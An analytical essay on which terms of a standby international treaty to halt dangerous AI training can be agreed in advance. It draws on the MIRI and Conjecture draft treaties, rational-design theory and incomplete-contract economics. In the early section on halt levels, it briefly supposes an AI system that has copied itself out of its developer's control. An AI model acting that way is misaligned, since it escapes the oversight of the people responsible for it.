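# Which terms of an international AI halt can be agreed before a crisis, and which must wait

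## What is a standby AI halt, and what would its text have to settle?

A standby AI halt is an agreement, negotiated in advance, under which states would stop the most dangerous AI training once an agreed event or decision activates it. Until then, the training may continue. Most people who argue for a halt fear that companies may build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. No standby halt exists, but there are full draft treaties for a halt that would begin as soon as the treaty takes effect, and negotiators of a standby version would probably start from one of those. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed example, the MIRI draft, with a commentary on each article. MIRI is the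 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley.

Three terms need fixed meanings. Covered training is the AI development that states must stop. The trigger is the event or decision that activates the duty to stop, and activation is the moment that duty begins to apply.

### Halting, and being able to halt

The idea of a standby halt rests on a distinction that Barnett and Scher (2025), two members of the MIRI team, had already drawn in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They use "Halt" for a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, which would last until the field had good grounds to think it could resume without catastrophe. They think this might take decades. The "Off Switch" is the capacity to impose a Halt, meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide.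 Building the Off Switch would not commit anyone to imposing a Halt. Barnett and Scher want a Halt but see too little political will for one, so they mainly ask that humanity preserve the option. They add that people who doubt the danger from superintelligence may still want the capacity, for instance to counter terrorism.

A standby halt lies between a halt now and an Off Switch alone. A halt now would oblige states to stop at once. An Off Switch alone imposes no duty, since a government could have a complete register of its AI chips and the legal power to close data centres without having promised anyone that it would stop. A standby agreement adds that promise, which binds states in a way that a draft they have not adopted does not. The promise is worth little without the capacity to carry it out, because a state that does not know where its chips are cannot stop their use when the halt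 is called.

A halt can also vary in length and scope. Barnett and Scher describe an emergency response to an acute threat (such as an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's control), then a pause of months to years, then a moratorium of years or longer. They suggest levels of the Off Switch that differ in duration or in the activities they stop. Two of their design questions remain unanswered and matter for every clause of a treaty. One is which components the world must develop well in advance and which it could add with little notice. The other is when to press the switch, given that false alarms are damaging and pressing too late may achieve nothing.

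### Why chips, and why so few states and firms

Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that beforehand. They use training compute as a proxy because an operator can estimate it before training starts.

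The operations run on specialised AI chips. To compare clusters of different chips, drafters count in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. On the assumptions in the MIRI draft, a training run that would take 16 H100s two years would take a cluster of 100,000 about three hours. Large clusters are also easier to find, since a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips draws as much power as a small city.

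The supply of these chips depends on a few companies. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Perhaps two or three TSMC plants support the process used to make most AI chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. The drafters acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

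Only a few states matter, for a related reason. The United States and China host most frontier development, and the drafters guessed in 2025 that an American pause alone would buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Taiwan is essential because TSMC is based there, but its diplomatic status makes its participation awkward. The drafters point to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a separate arrangement.

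It is uncertain how long chips will remain such a good means of controlling AI. Barnett and Scher warn that better algorithms may sharply reduce the compute needed for dangerous AI, and that more countries may learn to make the chips themselves.

### Treaty stages and annexes

A treaty becomes binding in steps. States first sign it to signal that they accept the text. Each then ratifies it, or formally consents to be bound, often after a vote in its legislature. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written at the AI company Conjecture, contains an earlier draft. Under that draft, all states may sign, the Secretary-General of the United Nations keeps the record, and the treaty enters into force 60 days after the second ratification. Any two states could therefore bring it into force without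 the United States or China.

Later changes to the main text, called amendments, are hard to get. Scher and colleagues note that states have never amended the NPT, in force since 1970, or the Outer Space Treaty. Drafters therefore often put technical details in annexes, parts of a treaty that the parties can change by a simpler procedure. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, makes administrative and technical changes easier to adopt than amendments.

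A standby halt adds activation to this sequence. Once the treaty enters into force, it binds its parties, but the duty to stop covered training does not apply until activation. The interval could last years, so a drafter has to decide, article by article, which duties start at entry into force and which start only at activation.

### The MIRI draft and its predecessor

The MIRI draft has fifteen articles and aims to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence until it is safe to do so. Articles I and II state its purpose and define its terms. Article III creates an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and at first includes only the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body, which runs the agreement from day to day. Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and puts smaller ones under supervision. Articles V to VII require states to gather all but small clusters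 of chips into declared facilities, monitor chip factories, and let inspectors verify what the chips are doing. Articles VIII and IX restrict research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. The remaining articles cover intelligence-sharing and inspections at short notice, disputes, action against violators (up to military force as a last resort), tests of new models, revision and withdrawal.

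The draft agreement has no trigger, and its ban on large training runs applies as soon as the agreement does. It also has no article on signature, ratification or entry into force, although several of its deadlines run from the date of entry into force. Appendix C describes a gradual path as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China begin with a joint declaration and chip tracking, then move to confidential disclosures and advance notice of major training runs. They next negotiate limits and test verification, and only then implement the agreement. At no point on this path do states accept a duty to stop if a trigger occurs, so the draft is not a standby treaty even with its appendix.

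The draft is also less finished than its length suggests. Scher and colleagues write that their numbers "should still be treated only as guesses". They leave much of the detail to annexes that are still to be written, including a precise definition of an AI chip, the methods for monitoring chip factories and the approved ways of destroying hardware. They expect that separate agreements might in practice cover different parts of the text, as happened with nuclear weapons. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. Article V allows 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, while the timetable in Appendix D allows two years for the smallest. These problems don't discredit the draft as an illustration, which is how Scher and colleagues present it, but a number's presence in the text is not evidence that anyone could agree on it.

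Miotti's 2023 text is much shorter than the MIRI draft. It is also a halt in force with its main threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, but it counts operations in a different numerical format, so the two limits are not quite the same. The MIRI draft bans new training above the threshold but lets existing models run, whereas Miotti would also prohibit possessing and using systems above it. Read literally, this would have covered GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which MIRI's *Summary* of its own draft places above 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti's text settles far less about institutions. States would commit to negotiating in good faith about an agency to enforce the treaty and adjust the thresholds. Until that agency exists, a yearly conference would review the main threshold, but the text states no voting rule.

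One article of the 2023 text is closer to an Off Switch than anything in the later text. It requires each state to develop an emergency plan for quickly detecting and halting dangerous AI development, for instance by stopping a training run just before or after it exceeds the limit, and to test the plan regularly. A standby treaty could adopt that article almost unchanged.

### Writing early or waiting

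Official activity in the autumn of 2026 dealt with related subjects but not with a standby halt itself. At the United Nations in September, world leaders called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the calls but asked for practical solutions. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported on a US bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, a national measure with no standby element. Also in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which might one day include negotiations on a standby halt. In November, a UN conference on autonomous weapons gave itself until 2028 to "elaborate" on a possible accord and made no commitment to binding rules, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los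 Angeles Times, 2026).

Those weapons talks illustrate why some people want to start writing now. A critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times said the talks were in their fourteenth year, and the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. MIRI expects that an alarming crisis or near miss could produce the will for rapid action, but such a crisis might leave governments only weeks. In that time they could perhaps sign a finished text, but they could hardly write one, and they certainly could not train inspectors or develop secure monitoring hardware. The MIRI draft cites an estimate of two to five years for developing the hardware.

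Delay can also make the task harder. Chips spread, and governments may build secret facilities once they see what AI is worth to them. Scher and colleagues argue that if developers have already trained a dangerous system, controls on training no longer suffice, and states would also have to police the running of existing models, which is more invasive.

The case for waiting draws on admissions in the same document. Nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. The drafters concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, and that a new method needing far fewer chips would require a revised agreement. They chose to regulate training and leave the running of models mostly alone, based on a judgement from August 2025 that existing systems could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence just by running. That judgement is now more than a year old and the field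 changes quickly, so states that had ratified a text based on it might be committed to stopping the wrong activity.

Some people who want a halt also object to a standby agreement, because it lets training continue up to the trigger. Scher and colleagues reject the idea of pausing later because the field cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and they think it is more sensible to stop early, at a conservative limit. If they are right, activation may come too late however well the treaty is drafted. A standby halt is then second-best, worth having because the governments that matter are not willing to stop now. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the paper under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still conceded in the abstract that the political will was absent.

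Uncertainty about the danger is a good reason not to fix a FLOP threshold for the next ten years, but a much weaker reason to delay agreeing on who may change the threshold or how quickly inspectors must be let in. Whether to write a term early should therefore be decided separately for each one.

### Six terms and three treatments

Six terms carry most of the difficulty. The table gives the choice that each one poses and what the MIRI draft has on it.

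| Term | What negotiators must settle | In the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Covered training | Which AI development must stop | Compute thresholds in the text, which the technical body can change |
| Trigger | What brings about activation | None |
| Verification | How states check one another | Duties in the articles, many methods left to the technical body or to annexes |
| Compensation | Who pays those who lose by a halt | No article; an appendix suggests buying chips or subsidising their owners |
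| Security exceptions | What military and intelligence services may keep doing | No general exemption; less intrusive checks at sensitive sites |
| Ending | When the halt lifts and how a state may leave | Unlimited duration, withdrawal at 12 months' notice, no article on when restrictions lift |

Negotiators can treat any of these in three ways. They can fix the content now, as the MIRI draft does with its notice period for withdrawal. They can fix only who decides and by what procedure, as the same draft does with training techniques. It does not list the permitted methods but makes the technical body responsible for keeping a list, subject to the Council's veto. Or they can leave the matter open and promise at most to talk, as Miotti does with the enforcement agency.

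A single term can also combine these treatments. To define which training is covered, a treaty might fix the unit of measurement, let a named body set the threshold, and leave open whether the halt will ever extend to AI methods that do not yet exist.

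## When do states prefer flexible terms to fixed ones?

States have chosen between fixed and flexible terms in thousands of earlier agreements, and political scientists have looked for a pattern in these choices. One widely discussed attempt is a research project on "rational design". Its opening article, *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001), assumes that states design agreements deliberately to further their own goals. If so, an agreement's design should depend on the problem states are trying to solve, and someone who understands the problem can estimate which terms governments would accept.

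They describe agreements by five features. Membership is who may join, and scope is which issues the agreement covers. Centralization is how far a single body carries out important tasks, such as collecting information or settling disputes. Control is how members make decisions together, and especially whether any member has a veto. Flexibility is how much room the agreement leaves for new circumstances.

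They describe the underlying problem by four features. In a distribution problem, several possible agreements would leave everyone better off, but the parties disagree about which to choose. In an enforcement problem, parties would gain by cheating. The number of actors also matters, as do differences in their power. The last feature is uncertainty, which comes in three kinds:

- Uncertainty about behaviour means not knowing what other states are doing, for instance whether one of them is training a large model in a hidden data centre.
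- Uncertainty about the state of the world means not knowing what consequences an action will have, such as whether a training run of a given size will produce a dangerous system.
- Uncertainty about preferences means not knowing what other states want. A government that proposes a halt may fear superintelligence, or it may be behind and want time to catch up.

Koremenos and colleagues offer sixteen conjectures, each linking one feature of the problem to one feature of the agreement, other things being equal. They use the word "conjectures" because they argue for these links informally, with support from existing mathematical models, rather than deriving them from a single model. Seven bear on which terms of a halt negotiators can settle early.

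### Adjustable limits and firm inspections

Flexibility can take two forms. Adaptive flexibility lets one member depart from the rules for a while without changing them. The usual example is an escape clause in a trade agreement, which a country might use when steel imports surge. Transformative flexibility lets the parties change the agreement itself, for instance through renegotiation or an expiry date. In a halt, a security exception would be adaptive, and a procedure for changing the compute threshold would be transformative.

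States should want more flexible terms when they are more uncertain about the state of the world. They dislike risk, and a rigid agreement may commit them to something that turns out badly, but refusing any agreement means losing the benefits of cooperation. This matters mainly for the definition of covered training, where governments will probably resist a threshold they cannot change later. However, when uncertainty is high and the expected benefits are low, Koremenos and colleagues expect states to avoid rigid commitments altogether, and think flexible terms determine whether states agree when conditions are more favourable. An adjustable threshold is therefore unlikely to win over a government that doubts whether a halt would do any good.

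States should also prefer more flexible terms when the distribution problem is more severe, even if nobody is uncertain about anything. A state gives up less if a concession lasts five years than if it lasts forever. This matters for compensation and for how a halt ends, since a state that would lose from a freeze might accept it only with a time limit. But renegotiation takes time and creates opportunities for hold-up, in which a party uses the others' dependence on the agreement to extract a larger share.

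Renegotiation gets harder as the number of parties grows, so larger groups should choose less flexibility. For example, commodity agreements among forty or so countries come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the G7. When renegotiation is too difficult, states may instead let a standing body adjust the terms. A halt between the United States and China could rely on the two governments renegotiating, but one with fifty members would need an adjustment procedure from the start. A treaty can also schedule changes to this procedure. Parties to the Antarctic Treaty could change it only by unanimous consent for its first thirty years, and after that a state could press for renegotiation under majority rule.

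Koremenos and colleagues say that flexible provisions help states cope with uncertainty about the world but do not reduce uncertainty about each other's behaviour. For example, a procedure for lowering the compute threshold lets the parties respond to a better algorithm, but it doesn't help them find out whether anyone is training above the threshold.

They expect states to use centralization when they are uncertain about each other's behaviour. Their model is the law merchant, a system in which a central figure recorded how traders had behaved and let prospective partners consult the records. A central inspectorate could do the same for a halt and help states tell a deliberate violation from an excusable one. Centralization should increase further when the temptation to cheat is strong, as it would be for a developer close to a major advance. States may then want a third party to judge violations,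 although concern for sovereignty limits how much power they will give it.

Koremenos and colleagues remark in a footnote that a state's willingness to admit inspectors from a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency reveals something about its goals, even before the inspectors find anything. This is a reason to start some inspections when the treaty enters into force, since a state's refusal in calm conditions would be a useful warning to the others.

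Two case studies from the same project refine this point. *Rational Design*, the summary article by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), reports Mitchell and Keilbach's finding from work on pollution that states prefer binding, specific rules when each side's benefits depend on the other side carrying out the exact terms. A halt is like this, because a state gains little from stopping if its rival continues. Morrow found that some slack is useful in treaties on prisoners of war, where it is often hard to establish who did what. If every suspected violation led to retaliation, the parties would feud constantly over things that might not have happened. A standby treaty could reasonably be strict about inspectors' access and more lenient about the response to a first ambiguous finding.

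### A central body or a national veto

Two of the conjectures support different designs for the trigger. When states are uncertain about the state of the world, they should want a central body to pool information, because each state has only part of the evidence and may have reasons not to share it honestly. In a halt, such a body would collect test results and incident reports from several countries and assess how close developers are to building a dangerous system. But the same uncertainty should also make each state want a veto, because it can't foresee what the body will decide and wants protection against decisions that would harm it.

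Koremenos and colleagues don't regard this as a contradiction. Centralization and control can vary independently, and states may use either or both. Combining them is awkward for a standby halt, because a veto slows activation. If every major party must agree that the trigger has occurred, the most reluctant one decides when the halt begins. A veto protects a government from a halt it doesn't want but leaves the others exposed if the danger is real. The MIRI draft would have this problem if negotiators added a trigger and gave the decision to its Executive Council, which works by consensus.

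Earlier institutions handled this tension in different ways. In postwar civil aviation, governments were very uncertain about the market and relied mainly on control. The airlines' association could set fares on the major routes only by unanimous agreement. The European Payments Union, which settled payments between European countries from 1950, combined majority voting with control. Koremenos and colleagues describe how the United States obtained majority voting in the union's managing board, while European governments obtained narrow limits on the board's authority and a veto over its decisions through another organization.

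A standby treaty could copy that division. A technical body with a narrow mandate would decide by majority whether the evidence meets the trigger, and governments would keep a veto in a political council. The veto would still delay activation unless the duty to stop applied while the council deliberated.

States could also replace the veto with a right to withdraw. Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses also protect a state against unwelcome decisions, and Koremenos and colleagues describe an escape clause as a kind of veto that a state uses only for itself. If the United States or China withdrew, the halt would probably fail, just as it would if either had vetoed it. But a right to withdraw after a notice period lets the halt begin, and everyone can see which state is ending it.

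### How well the evidence supports the conjectures

The summary article reports nearly 70 percent of the findings in the eight studies (25 of 37) as strongly positive and about 11 percent (4 of 37) as strongly negative. The table gives the results for the seven conjectures that matter here and the term of a halt that each is most relevant to.

| Conjecture | Term of a halt | Findings in the 2001 studies |
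|---|---|---|
| More uncertainty about the world, more flexibility (F1) | Covered training; security exceptions | 5 for |
| Worse distribution problem, more flexibility (F2) | Compensation; ending | 3 for, 1 against |
| More parties, less flexibility (F3) | Procedure for changing any term | 1 for |
| More uncertainty about behaviour, more centralization (C1) | Verification | 2 for, 1 weakly against |
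| More uncertainty about the world, more centralization (C2) | Trigger; covered training | 2 for, 1 weakly against |
| Worse enforcement problem, more centralization (C4) | Verification; response to violations | 2 for, 1 weakly for, 1 against |
| More uncertainty about the world, more power to block decisions (V3) | Trigger | 2 for |

These numbers are encouraging for flexibility but too small to support strong conclusions elsewhere. The contributors also chose which conjectures to address, and two of the eight articles consist mainly of formal models. The subjects include river pollution, commercial arbitration, trade, aviation, the enlargement of NATO and prisoners of war, but no article is about an agreement to stop developing a technology.

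Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, avoided the problem of selected cases by taking a larger, random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. She examined when states give an agreement a fixed duration. A fixed duration works as insurance, since a state that does badly under the agreement knows when it can renegotiate or leave. As her model predicted, states used it more when uncertainty was greater and when they were more averse to risk, and less when it was burdensome.

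Koremenos reports in her later book, *The Continent of International Law*, that the typical agreement in her sample has a finite duration, although the share varies from just over half of environmental agreements to more than 80 percent of economic ones. The average agreement also allows withdrawal but has no escape clause. The MIRI draft allows withdrawal too, but unlike the typical agreement, it has no end date.

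In the book's data, intergovernmental organizations have a formal role in monitoring 63 percent of disarmament agreements but less than a quarter of other security agreements. This fits the expectation that states centralize verification when they fear cheating. It also suggests that governments will accept outside monitoring even in military matters if the agreement depends on it, but it doesn't show that they would accept monitoring as intrusive as a halt might need.

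### Does uncertainty make agreement easier?

Much of the case for negotiating early rests on an argument often called the veil of uncertainty. Who loses from a halt depends on who is ahead when it begins, who owns the chips and which industries have come to rely on new models. A government that can't foresee its own position has a reason to choose terms it could accept in any position. Once the winners and losers are known, each will defend its own interests. Koremenos and colleagues say in one sentence that uncertainty about the state of the world may make cooperation easier under certain conditions. They do not base a conjecture on this, and they also note that the same uncertainty can make distribution problems worse.

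Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives a reason to expect early talks to be difficult. In his model, states first bargain over the terms and then play a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, they have less reason to cheat, because a state that cheats today loses many years of cooperation. But a long future also makes good terms more valuable, so each side has a reason to hold out for them.

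The longer an agreement will last, the more reason a state has to hold out for better terms. Suppose a better clause is worth 1 unit a year to a state, which would lose 10 units from the delay if it held out. The state should give in if the agreement will last five years, because the clause is then worth only 5 units, but it should hold out if the agreement will last fifty years, because the clause is then worth 50 (ignoring any discount for the future). Governments drafting a halt that might last decades would know that they had reason to hold out.

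Both arguments can be right, because they make different assumptions about what states know. The veil matters when states can't tell how an agreement will affect them, whereas in Fearon's first phase they know which deal they prefer. Koremenos and colleagues illustrate the first case with joint research on missile defence by Japan and the United States, which began before either knew whether it would work. Their example of the second is the West Coast salmon catch, where Canada and the United States know how many fish there are and argue over the shares.

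Governments already know where most frontier training takes place and who owns the largest clusters, so they can work out whom a given compute threshold would bind if the halt took effect next year. They know much less about who will be ahead in ten years. They are therefore less uncertain about how numerical limits and payments based on today's chips would affect them than about the effects of procedures that will apply to whoever is in the lead later.

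Shorter agreements may ease the problem Fearon identifies. Koremenos and colleagues cite a model in which, under certain conditions, a series of short agreements preserves the incentive to cooperate without the bargaining problems of one long agreement. For a standby treaty, this would mean renewing some terms every few years before activation. Renewal would be riskier after activation, since states could use each renewal date to extract concessions or prepare to resume training.

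The climate negotiations are a useful comparison because governments bargained over related terms before and after the costs became clearer. In *Rational design in motion*, Thompson (2010) followed the negotiations from 1995 to 2001 using meeting reports, national proposals, government documents and interviews. He looked at what negotiators asked for and why, because a flexible treaty on an uncertain subject would fit the rational design account even if states had wanted flexibility for some other reason.

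Thompson found that uncertainty explains the flexible terms of the December 1997 Kyoto Protocol quite well. The protocol required industrialized countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions to an average of 5.2 percent below 1990 levels. It also provided for reviews in light of new science, targets for successive five-year periods, withdrawal at one year's notice and a wide choice of methods. Every delegation that submitted a proposal wanted reviews based on the latest science, and almost no other provision had unanimous support.

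The protocol left important details to later talks, including how far countries could count the carbon that their forests absorb. By 2001, new studies had given governments a clearer idea of what compliance would cost each of them, and the bargaining became harder. Russia obtained a forest allowance of 17.6 million tons of carbon a year, then threatened not to ratify and had it raised to 33 million. Together, the concessions on carbon absorption lowered the average effective reduction in emissions from 5.2 percent to about 2 percent. The treaty had become more flexible again, but Thompson attributes this mostly to differences in compliance costs and bargaining power.

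This supports the veil argument only in part. Some governments already expected high costs in 1997, and Canada accepted a 6 percent cut although it expected its emissions to rise steeply without new policies. The holdouts also gained leverage in 2001 because the United States, with 36 percent of the industrialized group's emissions, had just withdrawn. The protocol could enter into force only if countries with 55 percent of those emissions ratified it, so each remaining large emitter became harder to do without. Governments can also use uncertainty as a tactic, as Saudi Arabia did when it repeatedly asked for more time to gather information before the talks began.

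Even so, the history suggests that it is risky to leave valuable details open until after signature. A halt would depend on fewer states than the climate regime, so any one of them could demand more in exchange for going ahead. Negotiators could probably agree early that a technical body will review the threshold in light of new evidence. They should be more reluctant to postpone questions such as how much computing each state may continue to use.

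Thompson also suggests matching the form of flexibility to the kind of uncertainty. If all parties face the same uncertainty, they need a way to change the agreement for everyone. For example, a new discovery about dangerous training would call for a new threshold. If the uncertainty is about how particular states will fare, the parties need room for individual adjustment. An unexpected burden on one country's industry might justify giving that country a different timetable.

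Kyoto also gave governments a choice of methods. A halt could offer a limited choice, for instance by letting each state either switch off its chips or use them for supervised, permitted work. But it could not sensibly let a state buy the right to exceed the limit, as Kyoto did, because climate change depends on total emissions, whereas a single training run might produce a dangerous AI.

### Power and unknown outcomes

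Thompson's finding about bargaining power supports an earlier criticism. *The Limits of "Rational Design"* (Duffield 2003) argues that the framework has no separate place for states' interests and includes little about power. Six of the eight case studies involve distribution problems, where earlier research gave power a central role. Koremenos and colleagues had anticipated this criticism, replying that formal theory offered no compelling results on power and that researchers could add it to the framework. The lack of attention to power is a serious gap for a halt, because the conjectures suggest that the parties will want an adjustable threshold but don't indicate whether it will be the one that Washington or Beijing prefers.

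Duffield also considers centralization too broad a category. A central body may consist of all the members, a few of them, or independent officials, and it may have the authority to do a task but not the capability. In a standby treaty, these differences matter more than the overall amount of centralization. For example, a body with the legal right to activate a halt is of little use if companies don't have to give it their test results.

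The project's leaders invited a more fundamental critique from Alexander Wendt, an international relations scholar who doubts that rational choice is enough to explain institutions. According to Koremenos and colleagues, Wendt argues that the project treats uncertainty as risk, meaning that states know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability, when sometimes states can't even list the outcomes. The project's leaders accept this criticism but reply that it would be a greater mistake to ignore problems they can solve because of others they can't yet solve. They also argue that states don't build extensive institutions until negotiators have developed a shared understanding of the problem, as they did in the early years of talks on global warming.

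The reply is reasonable for most treaties but less reassuring for a halt, because informed people disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction or only a manageable set of accidents. It does suggest that, if states need a common understanding before they can build much, they should set up a joint body to study dangerous capabilities before trying to specify the trigger in detail.

Wendt also argued that states sometimes follow ideas of what is appropriate, and then prefer rigid rules. He noted that human rights law has no exemption for mass murder. Koremenos and colleagues concede the example but point to a random sample of 149 agreements, in which 24 percent of human rights agreements had escape clauses, compared with 5.4 percent of economic ones. These figures count against the general claim, but an agreement can contain an escape clause and still have a core prohibition that allows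 no exceptions. If governments came to regard building superintelligence as something no state may do, they might accept a fixed ban on it and keep flexible terms for lesser forms of training.

### Agreements made in calm and tested in a crisis

The most serious difficulty for a standby halt is that activating it could be the kind of crisis that Koremenos and colleagues set aside. They assume that states deal with each other often enough, and care enough about the future, for cooperation to be possible. In a footnote to the opening article, they exclude crises in which "immediate incentives overwhelm longer-term considerations". They also note that if a first strike could paralyse an opponent, the problem of enforcement would overwhelm any dispute over who gets what. A government that believes it or its rival is months away from a decisive advantage may not care much about its reputation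 in later negotiations.

The conjectures can still help with the negotiation if it takes place in calmer conditions. They give reasonable grounds for expecting governments to want adjustable thresholds, central monitoring and some protection against unwelcome decisions. But they don't show whether those governments would obey once the halt began, so a treaty with exactly the terms its parties wanted could still fail as soon as it was needed.

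Negotiators who expect this would avoid terms that rely on goodwill at activation. Promises to renegotiate the threshold in an emergency, or to use a veto responsibly, are therefore weak. Terms that have already changed the situation by then are more dependable. If chips are in declared facilities and inspectors are on site, a state that breaks the agreement has less time before the others notice, so the immediate temptation to break it is smaller.

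A crisis could also make stopping more attractive. MIRI's hope that an alarming near miss could create political will assumes governments would see the event mainly as a shared danger. They might instead see it as proof of how powerful the technology is. The rational design framework can't be used to predict which view they would take, because it takes states' preferences as given.

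## Who decides what the treaty leaves open?

No standby treaty can cover everything that could happen between ratification and activation. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract, and they have studied for about four decades who gets to decide when a gap appears. Most of their examples are firms, but the reasoning applies fairly well to states, and it reveals a weakness in the voting rules of the MIRI draft.

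### Why agreements have gaps

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, assume that a contract leaves things out because nobody can foresee every event and describing the foreseeable ones in enough detail would cost too much. A clause would also be useless if it depended on facts that both parties know but cannot prove to an outsider such as a court.

After governments sign a halt, a developer might find a training method that nobody had in mind. Negotiators could try to list every conceivable method, but they would spend months on ones that never appear. American and Chinese officials might both know from intelligence that a data centre in a third country was running a banned job, yet be unable to prove it to a neutral body without revealing their sources. *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, a review article, concludes that legal enforcement often plays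 only a limited role even in contracts between private parties. It would play a smaller role between governments, since no court could force the United States or China to switch off a data centre.

In Grossman and Hart's simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention a second run, so the owner of the press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart call the rights listed in a contract "specific rights" and all others "residual rights", and they treat owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it. So even when a contract doesn't say who decides something it leaves open, somebody still has the right to decide it.

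Grossman and Hart's formal model has two dates. At the first, two managers sign a contract, and each then invests in the relationship, for instance by fitting out a plant to suit the other. At the second, they know their circumstances, and someone has to make production decisions that were too complex to describe in advance. These decisions are now easy to describe, so the managers can bargain over them. The model assumes that both know the same facts and that bargaining costs nothing, so they always reach an efficient decision. But the owner of the asset can refuse to cooperate and so gets more of the gain. Each manager foresees this at the first date and invests less if the other will capture much of the return. The harm therefore comes from underinvestment before the gap in the contract appears.

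### Hold-up

Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), illustrates this with a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant signs a long contract for pure coal but can't list every possible impurity. Ten years later, the impurity that matters is ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to supply it. The mine can charge the plant a high price to switch to low-ash coal, because hauling coal from elsewhere would be very expensive. A plant that expects such a hold-up may choose a site halfway between several mines and accept higher transport costs.

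The plant's owner could also buy the mine and order low-ash coal. But the mine's manager, now an employee, then needs his permission to try a better way of working, and he can use his veto to take part of the gain, so she has less reason to look for improvements. Taking a residual right away from one party weakens that party's incentives, so the right should go to the party whose investment matters more.

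*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) gives the example of a chef on a yacht. He can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer, but only aboard that yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later reach a deal with both the skipper and the customer. An equal three-way split gives him 80, which is less than he would spend, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef can replace the skipper and bargain with the customer alone. He gets 120 and goes ahead. Hart and Moore also conclude that one party should own assets that are useless apart, such as the yacht's galley and hull, because separate owners could each hold up everyone else.

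A government that prepares for a standby halt by moving its chips into declared facilities, admitting foreign inspectors and closing secret projects gives up some of its ability to act alone. If the compute threshold, for example, is still undecided when the crisis comes, the government that has prepared most thoroughly has the most to lose from failed talks, so the others can ask more of it. A government that foresees this may keep a reserve of undeclared chips. Leaving an important term undecided could therefore weaken the halt years before anyone has to settle that term.

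The model is also too optimistic for this purpose. Bargaining in a crisis takes time, and training continues meanwhile. The model lets the parties settle with payments, but Maggi (2011), in *Trade Agreements as Incomplete Contracts*, notes that governments have no efficient way to compensate one another. In trade disputes they typically do so by raising their own tariffs, which is wasteful. Governments could therefore fail to reach a deal that would have benefited them all.

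Some economists doubt that gaps in a contract need to matter so much. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that the parties needn't foresee events if they can estimate the probabilities of their own future gains and losses. They can agree in the contract on a procedure that will later make each side reveal the truth. In Hart's version, the mine announces its cost of supplying low-ash coal, and the plant can challenge the figure by naming a lower one. A challenged mine pays a large fine and must say whether it would sell at a price halfway between the two figures. Only a mine that had overstated its cost would agree to sell. If the mine agrees, the plant receives the fine, and if it refuses, the plant pays a fine too. In theory, the mine therefore reports its cost honestly from the start, and it no longer matters who owns which assets.

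Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model in which ownership still matters, partly because the parties can always renegotiate. Hart has since said that he isn't comfortable with the model's assumptions. He now thinks people aren't rational enough to use such procedures, since he knows of no real contract that contains one. For a halt, the objection that Hart and Moore were answering fails even without these arguments, because governments can't estimate their gains and losses with any confidence while the danger is in dispute, and nobody could collect a fine from them large enough to matter.

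### Rigid rules, discretion and arbitration

Horn, Maggi and Staiger (2006), in *Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts*, explain gaps in treaties by the cost of writing them. The agreement that founded the World Trade Organization (WTO) fills some 24,000 pages and took about eight years to negotiate, yet it is highly incomplete. By then, governments had spent more than fifty years trying to limit subsidies without finding a concise definition of one. In the model, every policy and every contingency an agreement covers adds to its cost. Governments can reduce this cost by making a rule rigid, so that it stays the same whatever happens, or by leaving a policy to each government's discretion. When the cost of writing is low, the best agreement is complete. As the cost rises, the best agreement becomes more rigid or more discretionary, until no agreement is worth having.

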